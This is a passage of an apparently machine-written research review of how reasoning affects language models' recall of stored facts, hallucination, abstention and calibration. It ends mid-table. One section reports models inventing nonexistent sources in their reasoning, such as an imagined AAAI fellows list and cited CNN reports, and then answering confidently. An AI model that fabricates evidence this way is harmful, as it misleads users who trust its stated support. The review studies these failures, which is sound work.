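Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Studies of mathematics and programming have usually found that training a model to reason improves its first attempt, but that the original model catches up when it has many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly makes already likely answers more likely. In factual recall, by contrast, reasoning seems to produce answers that direct sampling would hardly ever produce.

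An earlier study, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025), found that a model can encode a fact in its internal representations and still fail to state it, even when researchers sample its answers very many times. Researchers call this hidden knowledge. Because of it, no number of direct answers can prove that a fact is missing from a model.

A high pass@k can be misleading, because the measure gives full credit for a question even when 99 of 100 answers are wrong and someone who asks once will probably get a wrong one. Some correct answers are also lucky guesses, since a hundred plausible guesses at a year will often include the right one. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the effect of guessing in EntityQuestions by using only four relations with many possible answers, such as a book's author or a person's spouse.

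Calderon and colleagues looked at consistency. More varied guessing can raise the number of questions a model gets right at least once in eight attempts, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. Both numbers went up in the models with special training in reasoning, so varied guessing cannot be the main explanation for their gains.

Results differed for the three larger Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason. With reasoning, they got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. Reasoning may mostly have made their answers more varied.

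### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers and its own text to draw on. To separate these effects, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on each question with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer.

On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6 per cent with reasoning off to 26.2 per cent with filler, and on EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. To test whether reasoning mode alone explained the gains, whatever the text, the researchers also tried a single copy of the filler sentence. The long filler did consistently better, so additional computation is the most likely cause.

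A transformer that answers directly has to find the fact in one pass through its layers. Each filler token also goes through the layers, and attention components can use the intermediate results when the model produces its answer. The looped models in the training experiments gained similarly from additional passes through the same layers.

One question asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model wrongly answered 2019 with reasoning off and correctly answered 2018 with reasoning on, although its reasoning only restated the question and described a plan to search the web, which it could not do. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single copy. The two years are so close that luck could explain this case, but luck could hardly explain a gain of more than five points across a thousand questions.

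With normal reasoning, on almost the same questions, accuracy was 27.9 per cent for SimpleQA Verified and 56.9 per cent for EntityQuestions. Filler therefore seems to provide most of the gain on a single answer, but over repeated samples it never matched real reasoning.

Adding filler improved performance on SimpleQA Verified until the input reached about 2,000 tokens. Performance then declined steadily at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. This decline does not show how far it is worth extending real reasoning because, unlike filler, reasoning also adds new statements, both true and false.

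### Recalling related facts first

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly listed possible answers, recalled related facts or planned a search in its reasoning, and took few logical steps. They suspected that stating related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

To test this, the researchers had another model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and remove any that merely repeated the question. It also removed statements that gave away either the correct answer or the one Gemini had chosen. They then switched reasoning off and asked the question again, with the remaining facts as background. As a control, they supplied meaningless text of about the same length.

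The facts worked much better than the meaningless text and recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that full reasoning gives. Results were better still when the researchers left reasoning on and replaced the model's own reasoning with the list of facts. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less text.

The filter kept statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so it could have let some answers through. The researchers repeated the test with reasoning off and removed every statement that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still helped clearly more than the meaningless text.

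Their example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" It went as follows.

| What the model had before answering | Its answer |
|---|---|
| The question only, reasoning off | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
| Its own reasoning, which listed ten kings | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| The list without the tenth king, reasoning off | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| Meaningless text of similar length, reasoning off | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah (the seventh king) |

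Few documents are likely to say that Birendra was the tenth king, so the number 10 is a weak cue for his name. But many documents describe the succession, and the ninth king, Mahendra, was Birendra's father. Once the model has listed the first nine kings, it only has to continue a familiar sequence. The model had already encoded the link between Mahendra and Birendra, and listing the kings let it use that link to answer the question.

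The list also lets the model find a king's number by counting, so this case does not test recall alone. A model might have stored that Birendra was a king of Nepal without having stored his place in the succession. The EntityQuestions results are more convincing evidence about recall, since naming a book's author or a person's spouse involves no counting.

In the experiment, as in ordinary reasoning, the model itself generates the related facts. They add no information that the parameters lacked, and some may be false.

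### Training models to reason towards stored facts

Developers have mostly trained models to reason on mathematics and programming, where an answer follows from a series of steps. This training may prepare them poorly for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first added the words "think step-by-step" to questions for four reasoning models. Scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose by 0.8 points on average. The same words did not help the three open models on a mathematics test, which suggests that those models were already reasoning nearly as well as they could on mathematics. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, improved on all three tests, so the contrast between recall and mathematics does not hold for it.

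They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. The model made eight attempts at each question. An attempt earned a full point if its answer matched the reference exactly and half a point if it contained the reference answer among other words, with a small deduction for the wrong format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Training made higher-scoring attempts more likely.

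| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised the share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly to only 63.8 per cent.

Unlike switching reasoning on, this training changes the parameters, so the gains could include facts that the model learned from the training questions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model improved on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. But the gain on SimpleQA, which has the rarest facts, was only 0.6 points and could be due to chance. Perhaps the model had not encoded most of those facts, or training on popular trivia does not help with facts that are encoded but very hard to recall. The experiment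 can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its content. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model went from Rabindranath Tagore to an invented author called Abdul Hamid, while the trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling". In a case like this, the training seems to have improved direct recall more than reasoning.

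### Why the gains look smaller on Li's probes

Li tested 30 pairs of models, each with reasoning off and on, and found a much smaller effect. Reasoning improved the overall score in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was greatest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, the most obscure.

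Much of the difference comes from how the studies express their results. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58 per cent of the encoded facts it could not recall directly, which is 15 per cent of all the facts in WikiProfile. Li's score is an average over seven tiers, and most models have little left to gain in the two easiest. A model that gained 8 points in each of tiers 3 and 4, and nothing elsewhere, would improve its overall score by only 2.3 points. WikiProfile also requires correct answers to four questions about each fact, which leaves more room for reasoning to help than a single question does.

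Reasoning helped GPT-5 much more on WikiProfile than on Li's probes. The share of WikiProfile facts it knew rose from 62 to 84 per cent, while its score on Li's probes rose only from 75.8 to 76.5. The scoring may not explain all of this difference. GPT-5 reasons by default, and Calderon and colleagues set its reasoning effort to zero to get direct answers. If the version that Li treats as non-reasoning still did some reasoning, Li's comparison would understate the effect.

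Reasoning helps most with facts that a model has encoded but cannot easily recall. It adds little when the model can already recall a fact directly, and it cannot recover a fact that the model has not encoded. In WikiProfile, reasoning helped most with the least popular facts, nearly 95 per cent of which Gemini 3 Pro had encoded. It did not help at all with the rarest facts in Li's probes (tier 7), where all six of Li's landmark models had failed every question.

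Which facts fall in between depends on the model. In tier 6, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5 to 46.4 per cent. It is the largest open model Li tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, so it could well have encoded many facts that smaller models lack. But larger models don't always gain as much. GPT-5.5, which Li estimates to be larger still, went only from 67.4 to 69.5 per cent in the same tier, probably because it could already recall most of the tier 6 facts it had encoded.

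Abstentions also complicate the comparison. Li attributes most of the losses to models that became more cautious when they reasoned and abstained on questions they had previously answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11-point loss therefore does not mean it lost access to that many facts. Similarly, part of Claude Opus 4.1's 14.6-point gain may reflect greater willingness to answer, since Li describes it as a model that knows answers but declines to give them.

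### Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, none smaller than Qwen3-32B. They found that reasoning gave the largest relative improvement to Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the three. This is partly because the same number of additional correct answers is a larger percentage of a low score. The pattern doesn't seem to extend to very small models.

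The best result for a small model comes from Ma and Hewitt, who switched reasoning off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning section empty. Reasoning raised the TriviaQA score of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 41.4 to 55.1 per cent, well above the 45.2 per cent that GPT-OSS-20B scored without reasoning. On popular trivia, reasoning can therefore more than make up for a nearly threefold difference in size, provided that the larger model answers without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.1 per cent. The two models differ in training as well as size.

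DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from reasoning, going from 11.8 to 12.7 per cent on TriviaQA and from 6.8 to 7.4 per cent on Natural Questions. There is some doubt about this comparison, because the model scored about the same in mathematics with the reasoning section empty (65.5 per cent) as with normal reasoning (64.9 per cent). A model this small is unlikely to solve competition problems without writing out its working, so it probably did so in the answer instead. If it did the same on trivia questions, reasoning was never fully off. Even so, with reasoning on, it failed to answer about 87 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

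In the Gemma family, reasoning recovered 4 per cent of the encoded facts that the 1-billion-parameter model could not recall directly. The share rose to 11 per cent for the 4-billion model, 18 per cent for the 12-billion model and 21 per cent for the 27-billion model. Models trained to reason recovered far more, between 40 and 65 per cent. The Gemma models had no such training and reasoned only because of the prompt, so better training might improve their results. GPT-4.1 also reasoned only because of the prompt but recovered 34 per cent, so the strength of the model seems to matter as well as its training.

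The facts a model has encoded set a rough ceiling on such improvements. If Gemma 3 4B could recall every fact it had encoded, it would know 43 per cent of WikiProfile, more than the 36 per cent that Gemma 3 27B recalls directly. Better recall could therefore, in principle, help a small model a great deal. But 43 per cent is still well below the 62 per cent that GPT-5 recalls without reasoning, and the ceiling for the 1-billion-parameter model is only 14 per cent. These ceilings may also be too high, because the encoding test is lenient.

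Small models have the least to recover when facts are rare. In ten of the 13 models, the gap between popular and unpopular subjects was substantially larger for recall than for encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had encoded far fewer facts about unpopular subjects. Reasoning did not narrow the popularity gap in any Gemma model.

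## Longer reasoning and confident wrong answers

Reasoning cannot produce a fact that a model has not encoded, but the model still has to respond. It may conclude that it should abstain, or it may find more and more support for a guess and then give that guess as its answer. Both outcomes occur in experiments. Confident guessing would matter most in small models, because they lack the most facts, but training and instructions seem to be better predictors than size of whether a model guesses or abstains.

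### Fourteen models with more time to reason

Zhao and colleagues, who proved the limit on what reasoning can recover, also lengthened the reasoning of 14 models and counted their right and wrong answers to closed-book questions. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the closed-book part of the FACTS tests, and all 824 from FRAMES. Answering a FRAMES question requires combining several facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

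The researchers lengthened reasoning in different ways depending on the model. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget in tokens. For five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times. They instructed most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They omitted this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, both models abstained on over 80 per cent of questions.

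Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy. The length of o4-mini's reasoning increased more than eightfold from its shortest to its longest, but accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The clearest gains were in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. With the smallest budget, these models often had to answer before they had finished reasoning.

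The share of wrong answers changed much more.

| Model | Wrong-answer share on SimpleQA with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |
| Seven other models | no consistent trend |

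Most of the new errors replaced abstentions. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B had declined to answer 95 per cent of the SimpleQA questions that it got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, and the figure was over 85 per cent on the other two tests. The model was attempting many more questions with no more information about the answers. Under Zhao and colleagues' bound, the minimum share of wrong answers rises in those conditions.

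Small size alone does not explain the increase. It was largest in a model with about 20 billion parameters, but it also occurred in GPT-5 and in none of the five smaller open models. Those five were also the only models whose reasoning the researchers extended by adding "Wait". An effort setting may change more than the length of the reasoning, because developers train a model to respond to the setting, and that training could also make the model more likely to answer. Zhao and colleagues did not test adding "Wait" to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at a fixed effort setting, which would help to separate the two effects.

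### How a guess becomes an answer

One SimpleQA question asks what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AI association AAAI. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and answered "I don't know."

At high effort, the model considered 2008 and 2004 before writing that AAAI had recognised him "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under that year, that it recalled reading an announcement, and that his name was on AAAI's list of 2005 Fellows. It raised doubts several times and settled them each time by repeating the same nonexistent evidence. It ended up "fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer. Neither piece of reasoning mentions 1993, the correct year, and the longer one rules it out by stating that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001.

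Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, in which a model generates details that support its first guess. They found a similar case when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the amount of a defendant's bond in Florida in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model abstained. With 512, the summary of its reasoning cited CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents as all giving a figure of $2 million. The bond was $3,000, and the model had no access to any of those sources.

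The systematic evidence comes only from GPT-OSS-20B. Zhao and colleagues located where the eventual wrong answer first appeared in the model's reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared 46 per cent of the way through at low effort and 17 per cent of the way through at high effort, and it then recurred more often at high effort. They take this as a further sign of confirmation bias. But the high-effort reasoning was also more than eight times longer on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms, after about three times as many tokens. A longer text also leaves more room for repetition. The examples are more persuasive than these percentages, though they can't show how common the pattern is.

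### Longer reasoning that ends in abstention

Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, but they did not remember more. Grok-3 mini abstained in 93 per cent of the cases where it avoided a SimpleQA error that it had made at low effort. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 89 per cent. Even with longer reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave more wrong answers than two of the 8-billion-parameter models.

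Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception on FRAMES, where its errors fell mainly because it answered more questions correctly. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model worked out a birth year of 1958, ran out of tokens and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The model could already recall the dates of both premierships and only needed enough tokens to use them.

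Turning reasoning on, rather than lengthening it, also had large effects on abstention. The table gives percentages of all SimpleQA questions. The "on" columns use a short reasoning setting, and "off" means minimal effort for the two GPT-5 models.

| Model | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Abstained, off | Abstained, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4 | 40.6 | 2.6 | 37.3 |
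| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 39.5 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 33.1 | 47.4 | 63.5 |

The two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, recalled no more facts with reasoning on, but they abstained much more often. This made Qwen3-8B considerably less likely to give a wrong answer, though about nine in ten of the answers it did give were wrong. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret because its prompt also changed between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes.

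The wording of the prompt affected Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA far more than any change in reasoning length did. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to abstain if unsure, that share roughly tripled, to more than 90 per cent.

Extra computation can also be used to answer the same question several times. Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and took the most common one. This reduced wrong answers in all five models they tested, by 8 points in GPT-5 mini and over 15 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy rose consistently only in Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 4 points on SimpleQA. When voting removed an error by Qwen3-8B, an abstention replaced it 97 per cent of the time. This is probably because wrong guesses vary between attempts, while "I don't know" is always the same and so tends to win the vote. A single long chain of reasoning lacks this check, because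 each step builds on the guesses already in the text.

### False statements in the reasoning

False statements made during reasoning can lead a model away from the right answer, just as true statements about earlier kings helped a model name the tenth in the Nepal example. One FRAMES question asked GPT-OSS-20B to name the villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, but the model dated it to 2024 at both low and high effort. At low effort it got lost and abstained. At high effort it looked for a game from 2014, settled on the wrong one and described an alien spaceship called "the Ark" as its villain.

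Gekhman and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly with and without false statements in its reasoning. For each sample of reasoning, they had the model check the stated facts with a search engine. They left out samples that stated no facts or whose facts the model could not confirm or refute. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4 per cent of samples whose facts were all true, and in 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false statement. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

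Hard questions might cause both the false statements and the wrong answers. To account for this, the researchers also compared samples with false statements to samples with true ones for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the share of correct answers after false statements against the share after true ones. If false statements made no difference, the points should follow a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

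If the line passes close to the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that when the model answers a question correctly in 50 per cent of clean samples, it does so in about 42 per cent of the others. This drop is much smaller than the one in the overall figures, so differences in difficulty probably account for most of the original gap. Chance could explain some of the rest, because a share based on as few as ten samples is imprecise, and imprecision on the horizontal axis by itself flattens a fitted line.

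Gekhman and colleagues observed false statements rather than inserting them, so something else about a sample, such as low confidence, may have produced both the false statement and the wrong answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, points to this problem and recommends inserting true, unsupported and false premises into a model's reasoning and measuring how often the model reuses them. Without such a test, it is plausible but not established that false statements in reasoning cause many wrong answers.

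Gekhman and colleagues also calculated that if a system kept only reasoning that stated facts and got them all right, accuracy would rise by 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 points on EntityQuestions. The calculation relies on a search engine to check the facts, and a search engine could often find the answer itself. The gain is more useful as a target for training, which could reward a model for stating true facts before it answers.

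### Whether small models guess more

A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly. Nearly all the rest are abstentions. Li measured this rate on tiers 5 to 7, the rarest facts in the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, and found very large differences between developers.

| Models | Hallucination rate on rare facts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
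| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models | 11% on average |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 3–4% |

GPT-5 nano guesses far less often than the larger GPT-4.1, which is the opposite of what we would expect if small size caused guessing. This difference suggests that OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle uncertainty. Among the Claude models, guessing rates were as low as 3 per cent with reasoning on and as high as 28 per cent with it off, so reasoning does not generally seem to make these models guess.

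The type of question also matters. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 per cent of Li's questions about founding years, compared with less than 1 per cent for capitals. Capitals are much better known, and guessing a year is also easy because any four-digit number is plausible.

These rates are less stable than Li's term for them, "vendor signature", suggests. On SimpleQA, with no instruction to abstain, GPT-5 mini gave a wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly when using minimal reasoning, and to about 52 per cent with low reasoning effort. Many of Li's hardest questions, those about computer scientists, include an explicit invitation to say "I don't know". A low hallucination rate on one test therefore does not guarantee a low rate under a different prompt.

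Size affects whether a model recognises what it is being asked about. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places and other subjects from Wikidata, each with three specific facts. An automatic filter compared each response with a description of its subject, and a second check tested the three facts. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55 per cent of the responses that attempted an answer failed the first filter, meaning that they had little to do with the subject, compared with 12 per cent for the larger proprietary models. Among responses that passed, the share of wrong facts fell less steeply, from about 52 to 27 per cent. The first filter agreed with human judges only 79 per cent of the time, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

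Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two small models in the test, each gave a response that matched the subject 38.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that they recognised equally many subjects, but Gemma abstained much less often. Llama abstained on 31 per cent of all questions and confidently described the wrong thing on 30 per cent, while Gemma abstained on under 3 per cent and confidently described the wrong thing on 59 per cent.

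In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) removed knowledge as a factor in the comparison by using things that don't exist. They created about 62,000 plausible names, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names that never occurred in 3.4 billion documents. Any details a model gives about these things are therefore invented.

Among six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 3 12B supplied information in 73 per cent of cases, Mistral 7B in 34, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9 and Llama 3.1 8B in 7. The cautious models also tended to abstain more about things that do exist, so part of their good result comes from a general reluctance to answer. Together, the six models invented information about twice as often when asked what a name meant as when asked whether it existed, so a question that assumes its subject exists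 evidently makes guessing more likely.

Some models trained to reason did worse on these names than smaller general-purpose ones. Yet a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low, in contrast to its 25-point rise on SimpleQA. An invented name may be easier to reject after some thought, while a question about a real person's award gives the model many true facts to base a guess on.

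### Training to reason and willingness to answer

In early reports, DeepSeek said that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found more hallucination in o3. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) attributes such differences to how the models were trained. Models that first learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less than their counterparts without reasoning training. Models trained with only reinforcement learning, or only distillation from another model's reasoning, tended to hallucinate more.

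The survey of the reasoning lifecycle describes a comparison of 12 pairs of models that found the same pattern. All four pairs with both stages improved on two sets of factual questions, while most of the other eight got worse on both. But data, rewards and training methods changed together in these pairs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

Developers often use distillation to teach small models to reason. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary versions of similar models. The distilled ones hallucinated far more on three tests. This result also concerns what a model learned in training, and it does not show the effect of reasoning for longer on a particular question.

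Other studies use questions that nobody can answer, such as a mathematics problem with a number missing. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), fine-tuning models to reason made them 24 per cent worse on average at declining such questions, and using a larger model helped little. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt that described when not to answer improved abstention in models with and without reasoning training. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

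Shi, Zhao and Song identified a likely cause in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). After standard reinforcement learning, some models refused unanswerable mathematics problems more than 80 per cent less often. If all the training problems have answers, training gives a model little reward for refusing. When the researchers made 10 per cent of the training problems unanswerable, the models largely regained the ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems.

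Very little training can change this behaviour. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a reasoning model learned to abstain when a question lacked a necessary premise after only ten steps of training on its own outputs. A simple classifier could detect the missing premise from the model's internal representations just as well before this training as after it. The training therefore changed only whether the model acted on information it already had.

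These results may not apply to rare facts. A model can find a missing premise by reasoning about the question, but a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the model's parameters contain the date. The studies do show that a model's tendency to answer or abstain can change greatly while its number of parameters stays the same.

### Confidence after longer reasoning

A wrong answer does less harm if the model reports low confidence in it. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it states 70 per cent confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. This held even on tests of factual knowledge where both kinds of model were about equally accurate. The reasoning models' confidence rose and fell as they considered and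 rejected alternatives, unlike in the Mylopoulos example.

Studies that make reasoning models reason for longer have had less encouraging results. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Beyond a modest amount, more reasoning made the models increasingly overconfident.

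*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning length. On these questions, going from low to high reasoning effort raised average calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since every answer was wrong, a larger error means higher confidence in a wrong answer. The effect is modest, and the result doesn't show what happened to confidence on questions the models got right, where an increase would be welcome.

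These findings are compatible if some reasoning helps a model assess its answer and much more reasoning mainly increases its confidence. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no overall trend with reasoning effort when models estimated numerical quantities, and the choice of model made more difference. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model often used up its budget before answering, much as Gemini did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Comparisons that start from a very small budget can therefore make longer reasoning look more helpful than it is.

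Reasoning length also seems to make little difference to more recent models in *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests whether they make false statements about small artificial worlds. GPT-5.5 did so in 4.8 to 5.0 per cent of cases at every setting, including with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 per cent with reasoning off to 8.1 per cent at maximum, mostly because it made more mistakes about causes. *HalluWorld* does not test recall of stored facts, so these results are weak evidence of how the two models would answer questions about obscure people or places.

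### Varying size and length together

None of these studies tests rare facts while varying both model size and reasoning length over a wide range within one family. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they compare only neighbouring sizes within a family. Adding "Wait" had no consistent effect on errors in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. It reduced errors in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but not in the 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest increase in errors, but the experiment includes no smaller model from the same family.

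The Qwen3 models would suit such a test because they range from under 2 billion to over 200 billion parameters and can run with reasoning on or off. Researchers could give each model the same questions and the same instruction about abstaining, then record correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several reasoning lengths. They would first need to test which facts each model has encoded, as Calderon and colleagues did.

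*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) offers a partial substitute for direct evidence. It tested models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about what a robot can see, some of which had no answer. Prompting for reasoning slightly improved abstention in the 2-billion-parameter model and worsened it in models with 8 to 32 billion. If rare facts followed the same pattern, the smallest models would not be the ones that reasoning harms most. But the evidence these models needed was in the images, and the experiment only compared answers with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show how a small model behaves when it reasons at length about a fact it never stored.

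## What distilled and pruned models keep

Many of the small models in these experiments learned to reason through distillation, in which a small student model trains on the outputs of a larger teacher. Developers can also shrink a finished model by pruning, or removing some of its parameters. Either method can produce a model that still does well on some demanding tasks but recalls far fewer facts than the larger model it came from.

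### Learning from probabilities or from written answers

One form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a training text says that Rudyard Kipling was born in Bombay. Besides learning that "Bombay" follows "born in", the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token at that point, perhaps 80 per cent for "Bombay" and 5 per cent for "Lahore". He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the combined loss as

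loss = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_teacher

L_text is the ordinary penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight L_teacher gets.

The other form of distillation needs only text written by the teacher. Developers have the teacher answer many questions, usually discard the bad answers, and train the student to predict the rest token by token. If the teacher reasons before it answers, the student learns to do the same. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way from existing Qwen and Llama models. It trained the 7-billion-parameter version on about 800,000 curated examples, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025).

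These examples can teach a way of working because their solutions repeatedly break problems into steps, check results and go back when a check fails. These habits also help with problems outside the set, but a fact in one of the solutions helps only with questions about that fact. Even if every example stated ten facts that the student lacked, the set would cover 8 million, or about one for every 1,900 facts in Wikidata. Most would also appear only a few times, and Lu and colleagues' models could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes.

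### Early imitations of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Hired raters judged about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Closed-book scores did not match these ratings. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that two sizes of Llama answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent.

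| Training on ChatGPT's answers | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The models trained on conversations picked up ChatGPT's style. They wrote lists and summary paragraphs where ChatGPT did, and GPT-4 judged that almost all their answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57 per cent before training. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily mistake this style for accuracy.

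The 6,000 factual questions probably helped by teaching the models to give short answers and to produce facts they had already encoded. ChatGPT had generated the questions to resemble the test, and there were too few of them to have supplied most of the answers. Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view, describing fine-tuning as a light way to extract knowledge stored during pretraining. The gain therefore doesn't show that models can learn new facts without being taught each one.

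They also found that imitating conversations did not improve programming or problem solving, and concluded that small models needed better pretraining instead. That part of their conclusion has held up less well, since distilled reasoning models now come close to their teachers in mathematics. This is probably because their training examples spell out every step, which ordinary ChatGPT conversations seldom did.

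### The DeepSeek-R1 family

*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with several of its students on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. The models answered MuSiQue without documents. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* compares R1's students with the same models before distillation, so model size is held constant. Arrows in the table show the change from before distillation to after, and all figures are percentages.

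| Model | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
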